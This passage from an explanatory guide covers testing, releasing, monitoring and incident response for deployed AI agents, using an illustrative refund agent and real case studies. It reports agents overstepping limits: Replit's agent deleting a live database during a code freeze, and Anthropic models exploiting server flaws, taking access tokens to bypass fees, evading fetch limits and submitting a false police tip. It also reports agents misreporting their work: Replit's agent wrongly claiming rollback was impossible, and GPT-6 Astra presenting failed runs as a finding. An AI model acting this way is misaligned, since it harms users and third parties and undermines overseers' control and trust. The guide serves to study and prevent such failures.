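Finally, the engineer has to confirm that a practical repair works, because the replay used a replacement action chosen with hindsight. The shop might make the payment tool reject any request in which the item doesn't match the order. The engineer would add this rule and rerun the toaster request from the beginning, then rerun other failures that look similar. Rerunning some successful requests would show whether the rule blocks correct refunds. If the toaster request succeeds but the similar ones still fail, those failures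 probably have a different cause.

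## Checking each change before and after release

Rerunning the toaster request shows that a repair works on the day of the test. The refund agent can still get worse a month later, even if the shop has changed nothing, because other companies control much of what it depends on.

### Why quality changes when nobody touches the agent

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. The refund agent could drift or suddenly fail for any of these reasons.

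| What changes | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier puts a newer version behind the same name | A different version number in the traces |
| Supplier's servers | A wrong setting spoils some answers from an unchanged model | A few odd replies |
| Tool | The payment provider's refund call starts returning a preview | Missing refunds in the end-state check |
| Document | Somebody rewrites the policy and drops an exception for gifts | More refusals |
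| Customers | After Christmas, people want to return presents that someone else ordered | More hand-offs |

Some suppliers let customers stay on a date-stamped version of a model until the supplier retires it. This guards against only the first change in the table.

New kinds of request can raise the failure rate even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Suppose 90% of requests are simple and fail 1% of the time, while the other 10% are complicated and fail 11% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9% + 1.1% = 2%. If complicated requests grow to 20% of the total, the rate becomes 0.8% + 2.2% = 3%. (These figures, like the others for the refund agent in this section, are illustrative.)

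Running a fixed set of tests every day helps separate these causes. If the score falls, the model, its servers or the agent's documents have probably changed. If the score holds while the live failure rate rises, the shop should look at what customers are asking and at any live tools that the tests only simulate.

### A test set built from real failures

The agent's own failures are the best source of test cases. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, a VentureBeat article from July 2026, recommends turning every incident in live use into a permanent regression test, which checks whether a repaired failure has come back. Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies had no benchmark set, but a team that has traced its agent's failures already has much of the material for one.

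Each case needs the customer's request, the starting state of the databases, the behaviour of each tool and the required end state. In the kettle case, a simulated payment tool responds to the first refund call with a preview. The agent passes if it makes the second call and exactly one $40 refund exists afterwards, or if it hands the request to an employee without promising any money.

A set made only of past failures would be dangerously biased. Many of the refund agent's failures are wrongful refusals, so an agent that approved every request would pass all of those cases. The shop should add ordinary requests that the agent handled well and requests it correctly refused just past the limit, such as a claim made 31 days after delivery. The score doesn't estimate the live failure rate, because the shop picks the cases for their difficulty, but it is useful for comparing two versions of the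 agent on the same cases. When the shop adds cases, it should report scores for the old and new ones separately for a while.

Engineers can also spoil a test set by accident. Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture* describes a scenario in which a team pastes 12 test prompts into the agent's instructions as worked examples. If the agent then scores higher, it may only be copying the examples. The team can guard against this by withholding some test cases from the people who write the instructions.

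### Running each case several times

An agent that passes a test once may fail it on the next attempt. If it completes a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is above 99.999%. Which figure matters depends on the job. If a program can check a coding agent's attempts and discard the bad ones, one success in eight may be enough. An agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt, so the shop needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time.

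When the average success rate across a test set is 90%, the share of cases that pass eight times in a row depends on how the failures are distributed. If each of 100 cases succeeds 90% of the time, about 43 will pass all eight runs. If 90 cases always succeed and 10 always fail, 90 will pass all eight. Repeating each case shows which situation the shop is in. Cases that always fail usually point to a specific problem, such as a missing rule, while scattered failures suggest that the agent is unreliable in general.

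Repetition matters even more for an occasional fault. If a fault spoils one run in ten, an agent that still has it will pass all eight reruns 43% of the time, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the repair worked. That chance falls below 5% only with 29 passes in a row.

Running each of 200 cases eight times makes 1,600 runs, which would cost at most $480 at the refund agent's limit of $0.30 per run. That is affordable before each release, and a smaller set could run daily. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* also recommends varying the wording of requests and making tools fail, then checking that the final result is still correct, even if the agent takes different steps to reach it.

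### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

A new version that passes the tests can then run in shadow mode, where it receives copies of live requests while the current version answers customers. The software must intercept any tool call from the new version that would change something, because otherwise a customer could receive two refunds.

The new version doesn't issue refunds in shadow mode, so the shop can't check its end state, but it can compare what the two versions tried to do. If they disagree in 40 of 1,000 runs, reviewers can read just those 40 and decide which version was right. They will miss any mistake that both versions make. Shadow running also works poorly for long conversations. If the new version asks a question that the current one didn't, the customer's next message won't answer it, because the customer only saw the current version's reply.

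The shop then runs a canary release, giving the new version to a small share of customers, perhaps 5%. It should choose these customers at random and compare them with customers the old version served on the same days, because a comparison with last month's customers would mix the effect of the new version with the effect of the season. Each customer should stay with one version, so that a follow-up message doesn't reach an agent with different instructions.

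Before the release, the shop should decide what would make it return to the previous version. It might go back after any payment to the wrong card, or if more than 2% of the first 500 runs end with a missing refund. The current rate of missing refunds is 0.9%, and a new version that was no worse would exceed the 2% limit by chance less than 1% of the time.

Rollback means returning every customer to the old version. The shop can do this only if it has kept every part of that version, including the instructions, tool definitions, policy documents and scaffolding, and can still use the same model. If the payment provider caused the failure, rolling back the agent may not help, since both versions depend on the same provider.

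Rollbacks seem to be common. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, which sells communications software. Of the enterprises surveyed, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature governance, perhaps because they detect more faults or run more agents. In 16% of cases, companies acted because they could not diagnose what had gone wrong. Rollback is valuable in these cases because a company can stop the harm before it understands the cause.

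### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the new version fails in 3% of runs instead of 2%. That would mean 1,000 more failures a month, but random variation could easily hide it in a small sample. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates:

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

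The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the comparison a power of 80%, meaning that it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. With perfect labels, the result is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800 runs per version

The model judge from the earlier example, with a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, would flag 6.3% of the old version's runs and 6.95% of the new version's. The difference shrinks from 1 point to 0.65, and false alarms add noise:

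7.84 × (0.0590 + 0.0647) ÷ 0.0065² ≈ 23,000 runs per version

The agent handles about 3,300 runs a day, so the length of the comparison depends on how the shop divides them between the old and new versions. The last column shows how many extra failures customers suffer during the comparison if the new version is one point worse.

| Share on new version | Labels | Runs on new version | Days | Extra failures |
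|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect | 3,800 | 2 | 38 |
| 50% | Judge | 23,000 | 14 | 230 |
| 5% | Perfect | 2,400 | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | Judge | 12,600 | 76 | 126 |

The new version needs fewer runs in a 5% release because the old version supplies so many for comparison. But a 5% release graded by this judge would still take two and a half months, and by then the model or the customers may well have changed. A small release is much better at catching serious faults. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% takes only about 135 runs per version with perfect labels, which a 5% release supplies within a day.

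The shop can save time by using the best available check for each type of failure when it compares versions. An end-state check labels missing refunds almost perfectly, and detecting a rise in their rate from 0.9% to 1.9% takes about 2,200 runs per version. If the shop checks the results every morning and stops at the first significant difference, it needs a stricter significance threshold, because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm.

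### How well tests predict live results

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed companies about this in June and July 2026. Its article *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives the June results. A briefing from the consultancy Renascence, *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), relays the July results.

| Finding | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 |
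| Shipped an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer | 50% | 49% |
| Did so more than once | about 25% | 24% |
| Fully trust automated tests | 5% | 13% |
| Main complaint is that tests match real results poorly | 29% | 19% |

Trust in the tests rose even though failures were as common as before. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the rise came mainly from companies that had not yet had such a failure. Their confidence may therefore reflect luck or a short history with agents as much as better tests.

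The samples are small and self-selected, and VentureBeat advised reading the June figures as directional. The rise in trust is from about 8 people in June to 14 in July. Opinions on human review have been just as unsteady. In June, 66% of respondents either let some changes go live on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* puts the figure at 75% in July and 56% in August (Plumb, 2026). Such large swings within two months may partly reflect who happened to answer.

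The 50% figure is the share of companies that had at least one such failure in a year, not the share of agents that passed their tests and then failed customers. A company that released fifty changes had far more chances to report a failure than one that released two. The surveys do show that agents can pass internal tests and still fail customers. The June survey also suggests that many companies would be slow to find out, since only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

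Public benchmarks are also a weak guide to how well a model will do a particular job. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and people grade the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

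That gap may depend on only a few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round used 11. In a set of that size, two tasks on which one model got full marks and the other got nothing would produce a gap of 18 points. But a single index number can hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but lost on software engineering by 164 to 167. Other tasks can produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. A shop choosing between the two models should run both on its own refund cases.

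Averages also make unfinished work look better than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a task with a score of 65% has still failed, because Epoch would reject or revise the work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

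### Six weeks of degraded answers from Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic was using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but these missed three server faults that made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Some users complained early in the month, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback.

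The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on another group of servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Other users got obvious syntax errors in their code.

The third fault came from a repair. A model chooses each word from a list of probabilities, and in December 2024 engineers had found that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable word. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.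 (The postmortem dates this release to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.)

Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but nobody immediately connected the two. The routing also tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than average. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

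Engineers reversed the second fault on 2 September and released a correction for the first on 4 September, but the correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud until 16 September. They rolled back the third fault for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after further complaints from users. Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), declared the incident resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

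Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were too noisy and missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include a measure of how much worse the affected answers were.

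A customer renting the model would have had even less evidence of a problem. If the refund agent had been running on Sonnet 4 and the first fault had ruined half of the runs it affected, the agent's failure rate would have risen from 2% to about 2.4% while the fault affected 0.8% of runs. With perfect labels, confirming that rise would have taken about 21,000 runs from before the fault and as many from after it, or six days of traffic on each side. With the judge's labels, it would have taken about 140,000 runs on each side, or six weeks of traffic, roughly as long as the whole incident lasted. When the fault peaked at 16% of runs, the failure rate would have been about 10%, and an hour of traffic with perfect labels would have been enough to detect the increase. The second fault would have been easier to catch early, because a simple rule can flag any reply containing Thai characters when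 the customer wrote in English. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

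## Containing, reporting and learning from an incident

An incident is a failure, or a group of failures with one cause, that does enough harm that somebody drops other work to deal with it. The missing refunds become an incident once the shop realises that the payment provider's change has affected hundreds of customers. The harm to those customers depends largely on three delays.

### Three delays

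Time to detect is the period from the first failure until a person recognises that something is wrong, so an unread alarm doesn't end it. Time to contain is the period from detection until the failure stops reaching new people. Time to report is the period from detection until the people harmed have been told.

About 900 of the refund agent's refunds go missing each month, or 30 a day, and each missing refund does $50 of harm. Suppose the shop detects the problem after 10 days, contains it two days later, and tells its customers five days after detection. By the time the problem is contained, it has affected 360 customers and done $18,000 of harm. The table shows what one more day of each delay would add, assuming that every extra day without an explanation costs a customer another $2 in time or overdraft fees. All the figures are illustrative.

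| Delay | Length | Effect of one more day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 10 days | 30 more customers, $1,500 |
| Time to contain | 2 days | 30 more customers, $1,500 |
| Time to report | 5 days | No new customers, but 360 wait another day, $720 |

Harm can also grow suddenly. One of Anthropic's server faults in 2025 stayed small for weeks and then grew twentyfold within days, so an incident that looks small is still worth containing quickly.

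Reporting matters most when victims can protect themselves. A customer whose order details went to a stranger can watch for fraud, but only if the shop tells them about the leak.

### From the alarm to the repair

Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. The organization should decide the order of its response steps beforehand, because some steps destroy what later ones need.

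The first step is to stop the harm, which seldom requires switching off the whole agent. Sending all 3,300 daily requests to employees at $4 each would cost about $13,000 a day, far more than the $1,500 of harm from the missing refunds. The shop could instead remove the agent's access to the payment tool and have employees issue the refunds, while the agent keeps looking up orders and explaining the policy. If the agent were publishing card details, the shop would be right to switch it off completely, whatever the cost.

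Next, someone has to preserve the evidence before repairs begin. They have to suspend the automatic deletion of traces, save the exact version of the agent and its instructions, and ask the payment provider and the model supplier to keep their logs. An engineer who restarts the system first may erase the state needed to replay the incident later.

The shop then has to find every affected run, including those of customers who never complained. Anthropic initially missed an incident at this step after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR,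 staff found another set with internet access that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, but a search that finds four out of four could still have a recall as low as 47%, and all four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner.

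The shop can estimate how many runs it has missed by searching in two different ways. Suppose a search of the traces for the word "preview" finds 342 affected runs, a comparison of promised refunds with payment records finds 300, and 285 appear in both. If the two searches miss runs independently, the total is about

342 × 300 ÷ 285 = 360

Together the searches found 357 different runs, so about three are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of runs, such as those that left no trace.

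The shop can easily fix a missing refund, as long as it checks the payment records immediately before paying, because some of the 360 customers may already have got their money from an employee or through their bank. It can't undo other failures, such as showing an order to a stranger.

The shop should then tell every affected customer what happened, what it has done about it and whether they need to do anything. An employee should write or at least approve this message, because the agent has already sent these customers a false statement about their money. If the repayments will take days, the shop should send the message first.

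The repair and the regression test come last. The engineer should also run the new test against the old version of the agent to confirm that the test fails there. The shop also needs to find out why no alarm went off, which usually leads to a second repair. Wu's review of past incidents showed that new checks mostly guard against repeats.

### A deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

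Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and had begun that weekend to automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan changes without making them.

The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to violate the freeze. Separating the databases removes that access, so it is a much stronger form of containment. The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's account of the damage it has done. An engineer should try to restore a copy to find out what is recoverable.

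### Who owns the alarm

Three teams could each investigate the missing refunds, but each has a plausible reason to leave that to another. The engineers see no errors. The data team sees that promised and actual refunds don't match, but can't change the agent. The security team sees no intruder. Similarly, some of Rao and colleagues' participants didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

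The team that runs the agent should be responsible for responding to the alarm, because it can contain the failure fastest. One named person on duty should have the authority to cut off a tool without asking permission, and should stay responsible until the customers have been told. The data team would maintain the end-state check and help find the affected runs. Security would take over if there were signs of an attack or a leak of personal data, with an explicit hand-over so that two teams don't each assume the other is in charge.

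An owner in engineering has a conflict of interest, since the same team may have caused the failure and may prefer to call it minor. The shop can limit this by setting thresholds in advance. For example, any incident affecting more than 50 customers could go to a manager outside the team within a day.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how long detection can take even at a company that monitors its agents heavily. An automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the police tips about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form as a possible witness who recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description.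 It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the tip.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, says the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting a form. A check based on those rules could easily have passed the run that sent the tip, depending on whether it counted a false tip as destructive. A condition on the end state, such as "no run may leave anything on an outside website", would have failed the run.

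The dates come mainly from the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

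Detection therefore took 72 days and reporting took nine. (Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the day it shared the finding.) The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). After Anthropic called, they found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, so it was the recipient's safeguard that limited the harm.

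Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Nine days is short compared with the 72 before them, but a false lead in a murder case can waste investigators' time or point them at an innocent person. An earlier call, even with incomplete facts, would have let the police set the tip aside during the review.

The company's newer safeguards might not have caught the run either. The real-time classifier that Anthropic built responds to escapes and unexpected internet access, but this process had internet access by design and the model used an ordinary public form. Anthropic found the tip during an internal review, which also uncovered other unintended actions. Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

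- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's analysis tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, had it return its own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

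Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The false tip seems to have a different cause, since nothing was blocking the model. Although a false tip is misleading to the police regardless of intent, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. It says this view may change with further analysis.

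The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. (The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report mentions only the briefing.)

Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline, began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems, and built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing. Fortune adds that the company is modifying its training.

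Cutting off internet access is the most dependable of these changes because it doesn't require anyone to foresee what a model will do. The blocking tools passed a weaker test, because Anthropic already knew the cases when it built the tools. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. His argument seems fair, because nearly everything known about the cases comes from Anthropic, and the police could confirm only that the tip had arrived.

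### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties to monitor and report apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

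Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

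These limits start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't restrict how long detection can take. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the false tip, which would have met a 15-day limit, but the 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted. Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to look for problems, but it sets no deadline for finding them.

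The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 depend on the same high-risk classification, so in practice they apply from the same dates.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers events such as injuries from a loss of control over a model. The false tip appears to fall outside it because nobody was hurt.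 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its much broader authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This authority also covers ordinary companies, so a shop could face an inquiry if it knowingly let its agent promise refunds that never arrived. But the authority does not require the shop to monitor its agent or to report failures before the FTC asks.

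None of the refund agent's five ranked failures would trigger a report under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules or the two state laws. The agent isn't a high-risk system, the shop doesn't develop frontier models, and losing $40 is not a catastrophe. These rules normally wouldn't cover a coding agent that deletes a company's database or an assistant that invents news either. The shop still owes its customers their refunds under ordinary consumer law, but these AI laws don't require it to count or report missing refunds.

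Skipped identity checks are a partial exception because of data protection law. If a stranger sees a customer's order, the shop must generally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the customer without undue delay.

### Incident databases

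Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents so that organisations can learn from one another's failures. Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. Each database has its own inclusion criteria, and "AI incident" has no settled definition, so adding or comparing their totals is likely to mislead.

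The databases also depend heavily on news coverage, as a workshop participant complained. Until 9 October, there was no public account of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the only trace of it outside Anthropic was an entry marked as spam. A failure has to be noticed, disclosed and newsworthy before it reaches such a database, and companies often have little incentive to disclose. Dramatic failures by well-known developers are therefore probably overrepresented.

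Small losses spread over many people are especially hard to capture. Rao and colleagues cite the question of how a reporting system could record harm that affects thousands of people but may be impossible to observe in any single case. The refund agent's wrongful refusals are an example, because customers who accept them have nothing to report to a journalist.

An incident database can't provide a failure rate unless it also records how many runs the incidents came from. Fifty reports of faulty refund agents would suggest a much higher failure rate if the agents had run ten thousand times than if they had run ten billion times. Incident databases are still useful as a source of test cases. After reading about the SaaStr incident, for example, a company could check whether its own coding agent can reach a live database during a code freeze.

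To work out how often failures occur, the shop has to keep its own incident register. Each entry should record when the failure began, when somebody noticed it, when it stopped and when the affected customers were told, along with the number of affected runs, the cause and the regression test that now covers it. The register should also include near misses, such as a duplicate refund that an employee stopped just before payment, because they reveal the same weaknesses without the harm and are unlikely to appear in any outside database.

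## Dividing the budget between evaluation and new capability

Money the shop spends on evaluation isn't available for new capability, such as teaching the agent to arrange exchanges. An incident register shows what past failures cost, which helps the shop decide how much to spend on finding future ones.

### What evaluation costs

The table lists the refund agent's main evaluation costs. All figures are illustrative and based on a cost of $4 in employee time to read one run.

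| Cost | What the shop pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People grade 5,000 good runs to measure the judge's specificity | $20,000 whenever the judge or the agent's model changes |
| Test environment | An engineer maintains simulated order and payment tools | $6,000 a month |
| Test runs | 200 cases, eight times each | Up to $480 per release |
| Judge calls | A model judge reads 100,000 runs at $0.03 each | $3,000 a month |
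| Stored traces | 20 GB at $2.50 each | $50 a month |
| Reviewers | Employees read the 6,300 runs that the judge flags | $25,200 a month |
| Delayed releases | A better version waits for its tests to finish | $5,200 of avoidable harm per week |

The last row assumes the better version would cut the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, which would prevent 500 failures a month. The five types of failure ranked earlier do an average of about $45 of harm each.

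Most of the money goes to people. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues likewise said that keeping a person in the loop raises costs, and that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor. They also had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident in its system.

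Human attention is scarce even at a company that builds AI models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many instead build tools that summarise the agents' work and monitor whole groups of tasks.

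Evaluation budgets omit some of the trade-offs developers make to keep agents monitorable. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning they would use a slightly weaker model or run a model in a more expensive way so that people can still follow what the agent does. A company that made this trade-off would see only a larger model bill or a few more failures.

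### When review pays for itself

Judging every run and reviewing the flagged ones costs the shop $3,000 + $25,200 = $28,200 a month. With the judge's recall of 0.70, this catches 1,400 of the 2,000 silent failures:

$28,200 ÷ 1,400 ≈ $20 per failure caught

The spending therefore pays for itself if each catch saves more than about $20. The average failure does $45 of harm, so the shop breaks even if a catch prevents a little under half of that. The $20 figure assumes reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 70%, the cost per catch rises to $29.

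That average hides large differences between ways of spending the money. The table compares five of them, and the fourth row is for an agent assumed to refuse 10,000 requests a month.

| Policy | Monthly cost | Failures caught | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every run, review flagged runs | $28,200 | 1,400 | $20 |
| The same, with a specificity of 99% instead of 95% | $12,500 | 1,400 | $9 |
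| The same as the first row, after end-state checks have caught missing and duplicate refunds | $25,400 | 707 | $36 |
| Judge only refusals, review flagged refusals | $3,500 | 315 | $11 |
| Review every run without a judge | $400,000 | 2,000 | $200 |

Reviewing every run would cost as much as having employees handle all the requests, so the agent would save no money. It is also an expensive way to find the 600 failures that the judge misses, because reading the 93,700 unflagged runs would cost $374,800, or about $625 per failure.

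The third row matters most for the budget. End-state checks find 990 payment failures at almost no cost, so the shop shouldn't count them among the judge's catches. The other 1,010 failures cause $41 of harm on average. Each catch by the judge costs $36, so the judge is worth its cost only if a catch prevents nearly 90% of that harm, which is unlikely because some of it is irreversible.

Judging only the refusals is a much better use of money. A wrongful refusal does $60 of harm, most of it reversible because the shop can still pay the refund. Raising the judge's specificity to 99% without losing recall would save $15,700 a month under the first policy, enough to pay for most of a new set of labels.

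### Why evaluation loses in the budget

If the agent learns to arrange exchanges and this brings in $30,000 a month, the money appears in the shop's sales figures, but no account records $30,000 of harm prevented by evaluation, because nobody can identify the customers who would have lost money. The first visible result of better evaluation is often a higher count of known failures, which can make the team responsible look worse.

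Much of the harm also falls on customers, so a finance department that counts only the company's own losses will value each caught failure at far less than $45. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that little requires makers and users of AI to worry about harm to other people, and that suppliers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, so either monitoring must become cheaper or companies must become more willing to pay for it.

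Administrative delays add to the problem. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Rao and colleagues collected no spending figures, so these remarks don't show how much companies underspend.

Companies may leave the cost of human review out of the business case for an agent. Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises on such projects, surveyed 951 companies worldwide in 2026. Only 7% ran fully autonomous agents. The most common arrangement, at 38%, required human approval, and another 32% let agents work within limits and called in a person for exceptions.

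Bain warns that a company whose business case assumed full automation will not get the savings it approved. Suppose, again for illustration, that employees used to handle the shop's 100,000 monthly requests for $400,000 and the agent costs at most $30,000 to run. The expected savings are then at least $370,000 a month. Having a person approve 30% of the requests at $4 each would cost $120,000, about a third of those savings. The company will then be under pressure to cut the approvals, because they are the visible reason it missed its target.

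Bain's survey doesn't show how many business cases made this mistake, but it does show that savings from earlier automation often fell short. While 37% of companies aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, nearly 40% of those that measured the result saved 10% or less. Yet 44% planned to pay for generative AI and agents out of savings from earlier programmes. If those savings are smaller than planned, evaluation is an easy item to cut.

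Of the companies that met their targets, 50% let agents work without routine approval, at least within limits, compared with 38% of those that missed them. Human approval may have offset the savings, or companies with more reliable agents may have found it easier both to save money and to drop approvals. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't justify removing reviewers.

### READY: the cheapest review that meets a target

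A company that accepts the need for review still has to decide how much of it to pay for. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), which looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen standard. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data labelling and evaluation.

The company first chooses a target for reliability, meaning the share of cases that end correctly after both the agent and the reviewers have done their work. In the version that Chatrath and colleagues tested, the agent completes each case and states how confident it is. The system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a person. This gives

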